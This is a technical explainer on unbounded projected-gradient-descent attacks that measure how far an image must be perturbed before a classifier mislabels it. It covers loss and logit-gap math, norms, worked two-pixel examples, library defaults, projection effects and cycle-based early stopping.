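# Unbounded PGD attacks: measuring how far an input must move before a classifier errs

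## Adversarial perturbations and the two ways to measure robustness

An unbounded PGD attack estimates how far an input, usually an image, must move before a machine-learning classifier mislabels it. The attacker starts from an image that the classifier labels correctly, finds the small change to the pixels that most increases the classifier's error, makes that change, and repeats until the label is wrong. The size of the total change is the estimate. PGD stands for projected gradient descent, a standard attack that keeps the total change within a fixed limit. The unbounded version removes that limit.

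Researchers call a change of this kind an adversarial perturbation, and the altered image an adversarial example. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found that changes hardly visible to a person made image-recognition networks misclassify every picture they tried. Random noise is far less damaging. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1 reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but left accuracy at 51%.

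*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives three reasons to measure this weakness. The first is security, since someone may want to fool a spam filter or a malware detector. The second is worst-case testing. A system that fails once in a billion cases will pass a million random trials more than 99.9% of the time, but a deliberate search may find the failure. The third is scientific, since people do not make these mistakes and the gap measures how differently machines classify from people.

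### Scores, loss and the decision boundary

A classifier takes an image x, a list of pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1, and computes a score, called a logit, for each class. It labels the image with the highest-scoring class. Below, z(j) is the logit of class j, and y is the correct class.

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(y) = exp z(y) / Σⱼ exp z(j)

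The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class, L(x, y) = −log p(y). It is near zero when the classifier is confident and right, and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

Suppose a classifier gives a picture of a cat scores of 4 for cat, 2.5 for dog and 0 for truck. The probability of cat is then 0.81 and the loss is 0.22. If an attacker alters the pixels so that the scores become 3.1, 3.2 and 0, the probability of cat drops to 0.47, the loss rises to 0.77, and the predicted label changes to dog.

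A logit gap is the score of the correct class minus the score of another class. In the example, the gap between cat and dog falls from 1.5 to −0.1, and the classifier errs because the gap is now negative. The cross-entropy loss is a less direct guide to whether the classifier errs. With ten classes, a classifier can put a probability of only 0.2 on the right class, spread the rest evenly over the other nine, and still be correct at a loss of 1.61, about twice the loss at which the classifier in the example mistook the cat for a dog. For this reason, some attackers maximise the negative of the smallest logit gap instead of the cross-entropy. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) points out that this quantity corresponds directly to the classifier's decision, since its maximum is positive if an adversarial example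 exists.

To raise the loss, the attacker needs its gradient. Training also uses gradients, but there the weights of the network vary and the images stay fixed. An attacker holds the weights fixed and differentiates with respect to the input. The result has one entry for every pixel value, namely the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. The formula that Croce and Hein give for this gradient can be rearranged into

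∇L = Σ p(j) · ∇[z(j) − z(y)], summed over all classes j other than y.

A small step along the gradient therefore shrinks a weighted mix of the logit gaps, in which the most probable wrong class has the most weight. The step must be small because the gradient describes the loss only near the current image. The attacker also needs full access to the model, which is known as the white-box setting.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier's top two scores are equal. Crossing it changes the predicted label, so an attack that starts from a correctly labelled image succeeds when it crosses the boundary.

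### The size of a change

How far an input must move depends on how distance is measured. If δ is the list of changes to the pixel values, its L2 norm ‖δ‖₂ is its ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Its L∞ norm ‖δ‖∞ is the size of the largest single change.

If the four pixel values of an image change by (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0), the change has an L2 norm of 0.05 and an L∞ norm of 0.04. If every value instead changes by 0.025, the L2 norm is still 0.05, but the L∞ norm falls to 0.025. An L∞ limit thus permits a small change to every value, and an L2 limit also permits a larger change to a few values.

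Most published results use a few fixed limits, called budgets and written ε. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour images in ten classes. ImageNet is a much larger set of photographs, which many classifiers process at 224 by 224 pixels.

| Dataset | Values per image | Usual L∞ budget | Usual L2 budget | L2 norm when every value moves by the full L∞ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 0.5 | 1.74 |
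| ImageNet (224 × 224) | 150,528 | 4/255 | 3.0 | 6.09 |

Image files commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so 8/255 means eight levels of brightness. The last column shows that an attacker who uses the whole L∞ budget on a CIFAR-10 image moves it more than three times as far, in L2, as the L2 budget allows. An L2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly across the image, changes each value by only about 2.3 levels.

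These numbers are conventions. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust models, adopted 8/255 and 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet from earlier work, assuming that changes this small should leave the true label unchanged. The L2 budget for ImageNet is less settled. Croce and Hein tested at 3, while *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) reports results at 2. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that if an image file discards everything finer than 1/255, a classifier should not react to changes below that size. But this would justify a budget of 1/255 at most. The larger budgets depend on the judgement that a person would still see the same object.

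### Highest loss within a budget, or smallest change that causes an error

With a norm and a budget in hand, one can put two different questions to the same classifier. A fixed-budget attack addresses this problem:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A minimum-norm attack has no budget. It addresses this one:

m(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which z(j) ≥ z(y) at x + δ, for some class j other than y

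In both problems, the altered image must remain valid, with every value between 0 and 1. The second formula counts a tie as an error so that a smallest change exists. We call m(x) the minimum distortion of the image x. It depends on the norm, so an image has one minimum distortion in L2 and another in L∞. *DeepFool* (2015), which introduced an early minimum-norm attack, defines a classifier's robustness at a point in nearly the same way, as the size of the smallest change that alters the label.

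Each problem leads to a definition of robustness for the model as a whole. Carlini and colleagues write them as averages over images x with correct labels y, where D is a measure of distance and x′ is the altered image:

- average of [ the highest loss L(f(x′), y) among all x′ with D(x, x′) < ε ]
- average, or median, of [ the smallest D(x, x′) among all x′ that the classifier gets wrong ]

People who work with a fixed budget usually report robust accuracy rather than the loss. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every change within the budget. Clean accuracy is the same share with no change at all. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28% at a budget of 8/255.

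An error exists within the budget ε exactly when the minimum distortion m(x) is at most ε. If every image that the classifier already gets wrong has m(x) = 0, then robust accuracy at ε is the share of test images with m(x) above ε. Knowing m(x) for every test image is therefore enough to calculate robust accuracy at any budget, and plotting it against ε gives the robustness curve. Robust accuracy at a single budget is not enough to recover m(x), because at 8/255, for example, an image with a minimum distortion of 9/255 and another with 40/255 both count as robust.

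That loss of information is the main argument for measuring distances. The argument for a fixed budget is that it yields a claim others can refute. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a developer claims robustness to L2 changes of up to 1.5, and a single successful attack within that limit counts against the claim. An average distance gives no such limit to test, and a buyer or regulator cannot tell from it how many images are safe at a given perturbation size. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), who compared 102 attack implementations in *AttackBench*, also complain that the two families cannot be compared directly by their usual figures, which are success rate for fixed-budget attacks and median perturbation size for minimum-norm ones.

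Neither measure can be computed exactly for large networks in practice. Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no efficient general method is known. Researchers therefore use attacks to estimate robustness. If a fixed-budget attack misses an error, the reported robust accuracy is too high. If a minimum-norm attack finds an error that isn't the nearest one, the measured distance, which is the norm of the difference between the original image and the misclassified one, exceeds the minimum distortion. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) states that every distance a minimum-norm attack returns is an upper bound on the true minimum. Both mistakes make the classifier look more robust than it is.

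### From the smallest change to projected gradient descent

The search for the smallest change came first. Szegedy and colleagues picked a wrong label in advance and looked for the smallest L2 change that would produce it. They could not solve this directly, so they used L-BFGS, a general optimisation routine, to minimise a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss with respect to the chosen label, and adjusted the weight until the label flipped. This method would be exact for a convex loss, but neural networks are not convex, so the "minimum distortion" they reported is an approximation.

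They reported the size of the perturbation as a root mean square over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. Multiplying by 28 gives the L2 norm. Fooling a small network with two hidden layers took a perturbation of 0.058, or 1.6 in L2. Fooling a linear classifier trained with a very heavy penalty on its weights took 0.14, or 3.9 in L2, but that classifier also misclassified 20% of ordinary test images.

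Goodfellow and colleagues wanted a method that needed less computation and turned to the fixed-budget problem. They treated the loss as linear in the input. Under an L∞ budget, the change that most increases a linear function moves every input value by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. This method, called the fast gradient sign method, needs only one gradient computation. With ε = 0.25, it raised the error of a simple softmax classifier on MNIST to 99.9%.

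For a linear classifier, the method is exact, and the linear case shows how the two questions are related. Suppose the logit gap between two classes is w·x + b, where w is a list of weights, and pixel values have no limits. A change δ alters the gap by w·δ. Within an L∞ budget ε, the gap can fall by at most ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, so the minimum distortion in L∞ is the gap divided by ‖w‖₁. In L2 it is the gap divided by ‖w‖₂. With weights (3, −4) and a gap of 1, the minimum distortions are 1/7 in L∞ and 1/5 in L2.

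By the same arithmetic, tiny changes to many values can add up to a large effect. If the average absolute weight is 0.01, a change of 8/255 in each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image can close a gap of 0.96. At the same average weight, the gap that can be closed grows in proportion to the number of pixels.

Real networks are not linear, so a single long step can overshoot. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) took the sign step repeatedly, one brightness level at a time, and clipped the image after each step so that no pixel lay more than ε from its original value. On all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the repeated version fooled the classifier more often than the single step as long as ε was below 48 levels. Above that, larger values of ε did not make the repeated version more effective, while the single step nearly wiped out the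 picture's content.

Clipping an image to within ε of the original is a projection, because it replaces an image outside the permitted region with the nearest one inside. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) recognised the procedure as projected gradient descent, a familiar method for optimisation under constraints. They called it descent because they described it as descent on the negative of the loss, which is the same as ascent on the loss. They made it part of a larger problem, in which training seeks the weights that minimise the highest loss an attacker can reach within ε of the original.

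To test whether the attack was reliable, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, and they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The projected, fixed-budget form became the standard test, although Croce and Hein later showed that it can seriously overstate robustness on some models.

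"Unbounded PGD" is PGD without the projection, which leaves ordinary gradient ascent on the loss, so "unprojected attack" is a more accurate term. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) was an early paper to use it, as a check on the attack itself. Two models had kept accuracies of about 89% and 80% under PGD with budgets of 0.4 and 0.5, respectively. Without a budget, the same attack reduced both accuracies to zero. This is the expected result, because an attacker with no limit can turn any image into a picture of something else. Accuracy under such an attack is therefore a poor measure of robustness, and the distance each image has moved when its predicted label first changes is more informative.

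## The attack, step by step

To find that distance, an attacker needs the classifier, an image x with its correct label y, a step size α, and a maximum number of steps T. The attack runs as follows.

1. Compute the scores at x. If the top class is not y, skip the image, because its minimum distortion is zero.
2. Start from the image itself, x₀ = x.
3. Compute g, the gradient of the loss at the current image xₖ.
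4. Take a step, xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α·s). To measure distance in L∞, use the sign step s = sign(g), which moves every value by α, up or down. To measure it in L2, use the normalised step s = g/‖g‖₂, which has length α and points along the gradient. The clip function replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1.
5. Compute the scores at the new image. If the top class is not y, return this image and its distance from the original, ‖xₖ₊₁ − x‖, and stop.
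6. If T steps have passed, record a failure instead of a distance. Otherwise, go back to item 3.

Without the check in item 1, an attack on an image that the classifier already gets wrong would stop after one step, because the image is still misclassified, and return a distance of about α when no change was necessary. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) treats an adversarial example as meaningful only if the classifier labels the unaltered image correctly. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) applies the same filter before recording the full path of a projected attack on 3,000 test images per model.

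The test in item 5 adds almost no computation, because computing the next gradient already requires the scores at the new image. It also tends to end the attack early. Doldo and colleagues attacked an undefended ImageNet classifier with a budget of 4/255 and steps of 1/255, and found that the median number of steps to an error was three. Three steps cannot reach the limit of 4/255, so an unprojected attack with the same step size would have followed the same path on images misclassified within three steps.

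### The direction of a step

Under an L∞ limit, the sign step raises a linear loss the most, as in the fast gradient sign method. An L2 limit bounds the length of the whole change, so moving along the gradient itself raises the loss most. *Prior Convictions* (2018) gives the same two rules. Under an L1 limit, which bounds the sum of the absolute changes, the best step would change only the value with the largest gradient. For that reason, the PGD code in CleverHans, a library of attacks, rejects the L1 norm and refers users to a different method.

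Both rules discard the gradient's length and fix the step length instead, so the attacker knows how far each step goes. The gradient's length depends heavily on the classifier's confidence. With two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is the probability of the wrong class times a vector that points towards a smaller logit gap. That probability is 0.27 at a gap of 1 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10. If the attacker multiplied the raw gradient by a constant, the step at a gap of 10 would be almost 6,000 times shorter than at a gap of 1.

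### A linear classifier, worked through

Take an "image" with two pixels and a classifier with two classes, whose logit gap is

z(y) − z(j) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 1.

At x = (0.4, 0.2) the gap is 1. As in the earlier example with weights (3, −4), the minimum distortion is 1/‖w‖₂ = 1/5 = 0.2 in L2 and 1/‖w‖₁ = 1/7 ≈ 0.143 in L∞.

The loss rises when either pixel gets darker, so both entries of the gradient are negative everywhere. A sign step with α = 0.05 subtracts 0.05 from each pixel and lowers the gap by 0.05 × (3 + 4) = 0.35.

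| Steps taken | Image | Logit gap | L∞ distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.40, 0.20) | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | (0.35, 0.15) | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 2 | (0.30, 0.10) | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 3 | (0.25, 0.05) | −0.05 | 0.15 |

The attack stops after three steps with a measured size of 0.15, which exceeds the minimum distortion by 0.007.

Each normalised step moves in the direction (−0.6, −0.8). With α = 0.06, each step lowers the gap by 0.06 × 5 = 0.30, so the attack stops after four steps at an L2 distance of 0.24, compared with the minimum of 0.20. With α = 0.05, the gap would be exactly zero after four steps, and whether the attack stopped at 0.20 or went on to 0.25 would depend on rounding errors and the code's rule for ties.

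In both cases the entire excess comes from the last step. A change with an L∞ norm of r can lower the gap by at most 7r. Sign steps reach this limit, since k of them produce a change with norm kα and lower the gap by 7kα. The path therefore crosses the decision boundary at exactly the minimum distortion, and the last step carries the image past it by at most α. The same holds for normalised steps in L2, where a change of length r can lower the gap by at most 5r.

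The argument holds for any two-class linear model with weights w if ‖w‖₁ replaces 7 and ‖w‖₂ replaces 5. The norm applied to the weights is the dual of the norm applied to the change. SecML-Torch, another attack library, has a table in its *secmlt.adv.evasion package* that pairs L∞ with L1 and L2 with itself. Bisection between the last two images can remove most of the overshoot.

The guarantee does not carry over from one norm to the other. The sign path in the example crosses the boundary after moving each pixel by 1/7, at an L2 distance of 0.202, which is 1% above the L2 minimum. The normalised path crosses at an L∞ distance of 0.16, which is 12% above the L∞ minimum. The gap can be much larger with many pixels. For a linear model with d input values, the sign path reaches the boundary at √d·‖w‖₂/‖w‖₁ times the minimum L2 distance. This factor is 1 if all the weights have the same magnitude,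 but it approaches √d, about 55 for CIFAR-10, if one weight is much larger than the rest. Someone who wants L2 distances should therefore take normalised steps rather than compute the L2 norm of a sign path.

### Clipping to the pixel range

PGD limits how far the altered image can move from the original and also keeps its pixels in the valid range. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) distinguishes the bound ε, which describes what the attacker can do, from the domain constraints, which keep the example valid. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) likewise writes them as two constraints on one optimisation problem. The unprojected attack drops the bound ε but keeps the pixel range, because no image has a brightness of −0.1 and an error that occurs only at such values is irrelevant to a classifier that receives images.

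Clipping can change the measured distance a great deal. In the linear example, suppose the image is (0.6, 0.05), which also has a gap of 1. Without clipping, three sign steps of 0.05 would produce an error at a distance of 0.15, but the second pixel would end at −0.10. With clipping, the second pixel reaches 0 after one step and stays there, so each further step moves only the first pixel and lowers the gap by 0.15 instead of 0.35. The attack needs six steps and ends at (0.30, 0), a distance of 0.30. The minimum distortion within the valid range is 0.267, so most of the increase comes from the limit on pixel values. An image is harder to push across the boundary if its pixels are already near black or white in the direction the attack moves them.

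On a two-class linear model, both kinds of step remain exact under clipping, apart from the last step's overshoot. But clipping slows progress. In the clipped example, a normalised step of 0.05 still includes a change of 0.04 to the second pixel after that pixel has reached zero. Clipping cancels that change, so the image moves by only 0.03. CleverHans has an option, off by default, that ignores the gradient at pixels that have reached the edge of the range.

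The measured distance also depends on the scale of the pixels. Many classifiers first subtract an average from each colour channel and divide by its standard deviation. In *Torchattacks*, the paper on a widely used PyTorch library, Kim (2020) tells users to scale images to between 0 and 1 and put this normalisation inside the model. SecML-Torch's CIFAR-10 tutorial, *Targeted vs. Untargeted PGD attacks*, does this with standard deviations of about 0.2. If the attack worked on the normalised values, a pixel change of 0.01 would count as about 0.05, and clipping to between 0 and 1 would exclude legitimate images. So two papers that normalise in different places can report distances that differ by a factor of about five for the same perturbation.

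### Distance from the original, not along the path

The minimum distortion is the distance between the original image and the altered one. It doesn't depend on the path the attack took, because the classifier receives only the altered image. Adding up the lengths of the steps would also count any detours.

Suppose ten sign steps of 0.05 raise a pixel six times and lower it four times. The pixel has travelled 0.50 but ends 0.10 from where it began. The sum of the steps is never smaller than the direct distance. With sign steps, the sum in L∞ is also uninformative, because it equals α times the number of steps unless clipping or a zero gradient shortens a step. In the linear example, the sum and the direct distance are both 0.15 because no step undoes an earlier one. On a neural network, the gradient changes direction as the image moves, so the sum can exceed the direct distance.

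### Targeted and untargeted versions

The attack described so far is untargeted. It raises the loss for the correct class and accepts any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong class t, such as "dog" for a picture of a ship, and lowers the loss for that class. SecML-Torch writes the two projected versions as

- untargeted: maximise L(x + δ, y)
- targeted: minimise L(x + δ, t)

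under the same constraints on δ. The change in code is tiny. Torchattacks computes the loss for the target class, puts a minus sign in front of it, and climbs as before. The stopping test changes too, since the attacker now waits for the label t and not just for any error.

The minimum distortion m(x) is the smallest of the minimum distortions for the individual wrong classes. An attacker can therefore run one targeted attack for each wrong class and keep the shortest distance. The extra runs can help even though an untargeted attack can end in any wrong class, because the untargeted attack lowers a weighted mix of all the gaps rather than the gap for one class, as the formula for the cross-entropy gradient shows.

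Untargeted and targeted attacks can differ even on a linear classifier with three classes. Suppose the correct class leads each wrong class by 1. The gap to the first wrong class depends only on the first pixel, and the gap to the second only on the second pixel, each with a weight of 5. Changing one pixel by 0.2 closes one gap, so the minimum L2 distortion is 0.2. Because both wrong classes are equally probable, the untargeted attack changes both pixels equally and reaches the boundary only at 0.2 × √2 ≈ 0.283, 41% farther than necessary. A targeted attack on either class, with very small steps, reaches the boundary at about 0.206.

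Trying every wrong class as the target takes nine runs per image on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Croce and Hein use nine target classes for the targeted attacks in AutoAttack, their standard set of fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks. When the goal is to find the nearest error of any kind, a targeted attack should stop at the first wrong label, even if it isn't the target.

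### What common libraries do

Most people run PGD from a library, and the usual implementations lack the stopping test. The PGD code in Torchattacks repeats the step a set number of times and returns the last image without checking the predicted label, and its L2 version does the same. The loop in an older TensorFlow release of CleverHans also ends only after the requested number of steps. The current Foolbox documentation lists an early-stopping option for the Carlini–Wagner attack, a minimum-norm method, but not for PGD. Doldo and colleagues found no success test in the PGD implementations of Foolbox, CleverHans or ART, another library.

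Continuing to step after the first error is harmless in a fixed-budget test, since all changes within the budget count equally, but it inflates a distance measurement. In the linear example, ten sign steps of 0.05 starting from (0.4, 0.2) end at (0, 0). The last image is 0.40 from the original, while the first error occurred at a distance of 0.15.

Intel Labs lists early stopping among the features of its library MART, and Foolbox used to have it too. *Foolbox* (2017), which introduced the library, says that its attacks tuned their own settings to find the smallest perturbation. According to the documentation of an older release, Foolbox's *Gradient-based attacks*, each PGD run stopped at the first error by default, and a binary search of 20 rounds varied ε while keeping the ratio of step size to ε constant. A "PGD distance" from such a release therefore comes from repeated projected attacks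 with different budgets, and is not comparable with the result of a single unprojected run.

Anyone adapting a current implementation must also set ε large enough that the projection has no effect. With pixels between 0 and 1, no value can move by more than 1, so ε = 1 is enough in L∞. With its default checks on, CleverHans rejects any ε larger than the width of the pixel range. In L2, the largest possible change is √d, about 55.4 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels.

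Raising ε has side effects, because other settings depend on it.

| Library (L∞ PGD) | Default step size | Default steps | Random start by default | Furthest a pixel can move at ε = 1, starting from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torchattacks | 2/255 | 10 | yes | 0.08 |
| CleverHans | 0.05 | 10 | yes | 0.5 |
| Foolbox | ε/30 | 40 | yes | 1 |

In Foolbox, the step size grows with ε. At ε = 1, a single step is 0.033, or 8.5 brightness levels, more than the usual budget for a whole attack on CIFAR-10. The L2 version has a default step of ε/40, so ε = 55.4 produces steps of 1.39, nearly three times the usual L2 budget. Foolbox also accepts an absolute step size, which overrides the relative one.

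Torchattacks has the opposite problem. Its step size stays the same, but ten steps of 2/255 can move a pixel by at most 20/255. Removing the explicit budget therefore still leaves the perturbation bounded unless the user also raises the step cap.

The random start is a bigger problem. All three libraries begin at a random point within ε of the original unless the user turns this off. At ε = 8/255, this barely changes the image. At ε = 1, Torchattacks adds a random number between −1 and 1 to every value and then clips. On average, half the values end up at exactly 0 or 1 and the rest are spread evenly between them, so little of the picture remains. The classifier will probably mislabel the result before the attack takes a step, and the measured distance will then reflect the noise.

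Calling the fast gradient sign method repeatedly is often easier than using a PGD function. With ε = α, each call takes one sign step, so the user can feed each result into the next call and check the predicted class in between. The user must supply the correct label every time. If it is missing, the PGD code in CleverHans, for example, substitutes the class the model currently predicts. When images run in a batch, the user also has to save each image when it is first misclassified, since the others may need more steps.

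Implementations can give different results even when their settings match. The SecML-Torch tutorial runs the same untargeted attack on five CIFAR-10 images using its own code, Foolbox and Adversarial Library. Robust accuracy was 20% with Foolbox and 0% with the other two implementations, a difference of one image. The gap was larger in the targeted version, where Foolbox reached the chosen class on one image and the other implementations reached it on all five. The tutorial does not explain the gap. The two-pixel classifier above is a convenient check on any new implementation, because sign steps of 0.05 from (0.4, 0.2) must stop after three steps, at an L∞ distance of 0.15.

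## What projection onto a fixed budget changes

One extra operation turns the unprojected attack back into standard PGD. After every step, the attacker replaces the image with the nearest one that lies within ε of the original:

xₖ₊₁ = clip(Π(xₖ + α·s))

Here s is the sign step or the normalised step, as before, and Π is the projection onto the ball, which is the set of images within ε of the original. In L∞, this ball is a cube, and the projection moves any value that has changed by more than ε back to exactly ε from its original value. In L2, if the whole change δ is longer than ε, the projection multiplies it by ε/‖δ‖₂ to shorten it to length ε. Projection leaves an image inside the ball unchanged. Clipping to the pixel range afterwards cannot move the image out of the ball, because the original has valid pixels and clipping only brings values closer to it.

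On the linear classifier with two pixels, the unprojected attack starts at (0.4, 0.2), takes sign steps of 0.05, and reaches an error after three steps, at a distance of 0.15. With a budget of 0.12, the first two steps are the same, but projection shortens the third, which ends at (0.28, 0.08), where the logit gap is still 0.16. Every later step ends at the same point, so the projected attack reports no error within 0.12. Both results are correct, since the minimum distortion is 0.143.

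| | Unprojected attack | Projected attack with budget ε |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Raise the loss until the label changes | Reach the highest loss within ε |
| Stopping rule | First error, or T steps | T steps, or the first error if the code tests for it |
| Result for one image | A distance, or a failure after T steps | Error found or not found within ε |
| Steps needed | About the distance divided by α, more if the path bends | All T whenever no error turns up |

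The projected and unprojected attacks both update the input to increase the loss. This matches the goal of the projected attack, which is to maximise the loss within a fixed budget. The unprojected attack is used to find a short distance to a misclassification, but nothing in its update keeps that distance short.

An attack can also stop when another step barely raises the objective. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) used this rule in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* and chose each step size by a line search. They allowed 1,000 steps, but about a hundred were usually enough.

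A projected attack that runs for a set number of steps can find an error and then lose it if a later step moves the image back across the boundary. The image then counts as robust by mistake. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues found this fault in the PGD code of four widely used libraries (*Indicators of Attack Failure*, 2021). They fix it by wrapping the attack in a function that stores the best image so far, which is unnecessary if the attack stops at the first error. Cinà and colleagues built a similar safeguard into AttackBench.

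### The same path up to the surface

Projection does nothing while the image stays inside the ball. Attacks with and without projection that share the same loss, start and step size therefore produce the same images until a step would leave the ball. After k sign steps of size α from the original image, no pixel value has moved by more than kα, so the two attacks cannot differ during the first ε/α steps. The same holds in L2, because k normalised steps of length α end at most kα from the start. If the path bends, it reaches the ball's surface somewhat later.

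With the common choice α = ε/4, projection cannot alter the attack until the fifth step. Doldo and colleagues used this setting on the undefended ImageNet classifier that failed after a median of three steps, so for at least half of the images, the classifier failed before projection could have any effect.

More surprisingly, this also holds for successful attacks on defended models. Doldo and colleagues tested twelve such models from RobustBench and allowed 1,000 steps per image. Successful attacks took a median of three steps on eleven models and two on the twelfth. The means ranged from 2.95 to 7.96 because a few images took much longer.

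The paths do separate on images where the attack fails to cause an error within the budget, and on a defended model these are often the majority. ConvNeXt-L, an ImageNet model among the twelve, kept the correct label on three quarters of the images it had classified correctly before the attack. For those images, the unprojected attack would have continued outwards after the fourth step, while the projected attack had 996 more steps to take inside the ball.

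A random start removes the shared path, because projection then affects the path from the first step. Durgule began each run at a random point in the ball and took steps of ε/4. If a value starts within ε/4 of the limit it is moving towards, its first step crosses that limit. Ignoring the limits on pixel brightness, this happens to one value in eight.

### Sliding along the surface

At the surface of an L2 ball, one part of a step points directly away from the original input and another runs along the surface. Projection cancels the first part and keeps most of the second, so the attack can keep raising the loss by moving along the surface at a constant distance from the original. In L∞, projection acts on each pixel value separately. A value at its limit stays there while the gradient pushes it outwards, and the other values can still move. According to *On Neural Network approximation of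 ideal adversarial attack* (2023), the continuous version of the process stops on the surface only where the gradient is perpendicular to the surface or zero.

A classifier with a curved boundary shows why sliding helps. Take two pixels and two classes again, with the logit gap

z(y) − z(j) = 1 − x₁ − 4x₂².

The original image is black, (0, 0), and has a gap of 1. Brightening the first pixel lowers the gap at a constant rate. Brightening the second pixel has almost no effect while it is dark, but the effect grows as it brightens. At (0, 0), the gradient for the second pixel is zero, so an attack starting there would change only the first pixel and reach an error at a distance of 1. We therefore start the search at (0, 0.01), a small offset like one a random start would give, and still measure distance from (0, 0).

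The loss rises fastest in the direction (1, 8x₂), so with very small normalised steps the unprojected attack follows the curve x₂ = 0.01·exp(8x₁). It changes almost only the first pixel at first, then mostly the second. It crosses the decision boundary at about (0.45, 0.37), which is 0.58 from the original input.

A closer misclassified input exists. On the boundary, x₂² = (1 − x₁)/4, so the squared distance from the original is x₁² + (1 − x₁)/4. This is smallest at x₁ = 1/8, where it equals 15/64. The minimum distortion is √(15/64) ≈ 0.484, so the unprojected attack went 21% farther than necessary. Nearly all the excess comes from early in the path, when the attack brightened the first pixel too much. The last step's overshoot is negligible here.

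With a budget of 0.5, the projected attack follows the same curve until its distance from the start reaches the budget near (0.416, 0.278), where the gap is still 0.275. A further step of 0.01 leads to (0.420, 0.287), at a distance of 0.508. Projection then shrinks both values by 1.7%, to (0.413, 0.282). The first pixel is now slightly darker than before the step, the second is slightly brighter, and the gap has fallen to 0.269.

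Further steps continue this exchange. On the surface of the ball, x₂² = 0.25 − x₁², so the gap equals x₁(4x₁ − 1), which reaches zero when x₁ has fallen to 0.25. The attack moves along the surface to that point and succeeds.

| | Image | Distance from original | Steps at α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprojected attack, first error | (0.45, 0.37) | 0.58 | about 630 |
| Projected attack, reaches the surface | (0.42, 0.28) | 0.50 | about 530 |
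| Projected attack, first error | (0.25, 0.43) | 0.50 | about 1,130 |
| Nearest error | (0.125, 0.47) | 0.484 | – |

Projecting onto the budget found a closer error but took nearly twice as many steps. The error was closer only because 0.5 happened to be a good choice of radius. A ball with a radius below 0.484 contains no errors. With a radius above 0.584, the attack crosses the decision boundary before it reaches the ball's surface, so if it stops at the first error, it returns the same distance of 0.58 as the unprojected attack.

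An attack can sometimes search a ball better by leaving it temporarily than by projecting onto it after every step. *Mind the box* (2021) describes an attack for L1 budgets that first searches a larger ball and later returns to the permitted one. This attack reached a higher loss than a version that stayed within the budget throughout. Searching the larger ball gave it a high-loss starting point, from which a few steps inside the permitted ball were enough to beat older PGD attacks.

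### Cycles

When a projected attack fails, it often ends up moving in a loop along the surface. PGD with a fixed step size computes the next image from the current one alone, so if the attack returns to an image it has already visited, it will repeat the same sequence until the steps run out.

Sign steps make the attack likely to return to points it has already visited. With α = ε/4 and a start at the original input, each pixel value has only nine possible offsets, from −ε to ε in steps of ε/4, plus a few more that clipping to the pixel range can create. If the best offset lies between two of these, each step overshoots it, the sign of the gradient flips, and the next step goes back.

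Doldo and colleagues illustrate this in two dimensions with an image whose nearest error lies just outside the permitted square. The attack alternates between two points on the edge of the square, one on each side of the best point. Without projection, it would have continued outwards towards the error.

They turned this into a stopping rule. Their code keeps a short fingerprint of every perturbation and ends the run when one recurs. A run that has entered a loop can never succeed, so the rule leaves robust accuracy unchanged, and it was identical on all twelve models. The savings varied widely:

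- On eight models, the number of steps fell by 90% to 96%, which makes the attack about 10 to 28 times cheaper.
- On two models, it fell by 42% and 46%.
- On two CIFAR-100 models, it fell by less than 2%, because most of the surviving images had not begun to repeat within 1,000 steps. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

Reductions this large are possible because failed runs take up nearly all the steps in a fixed-budget test. On ConvNeXt-L, standard PGD took 29.1 million steps, but only about 36,000 were spent on images where it fooled the classifier. On the eight models with the largest reductions, a cycle appeared after 33 to 88 steps for the median image that survived the attack.

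A cycle proves that one run has failed, but the ball may still contain an error elsewhere. Doldo and colleagues checked this on seven CIFAR models by restarting from a new random point whenever a cycle appeared. Robust accuracy fell by at most 0.34 percentage points, which means that restarting found errors for few of the images whose runs had cycled.

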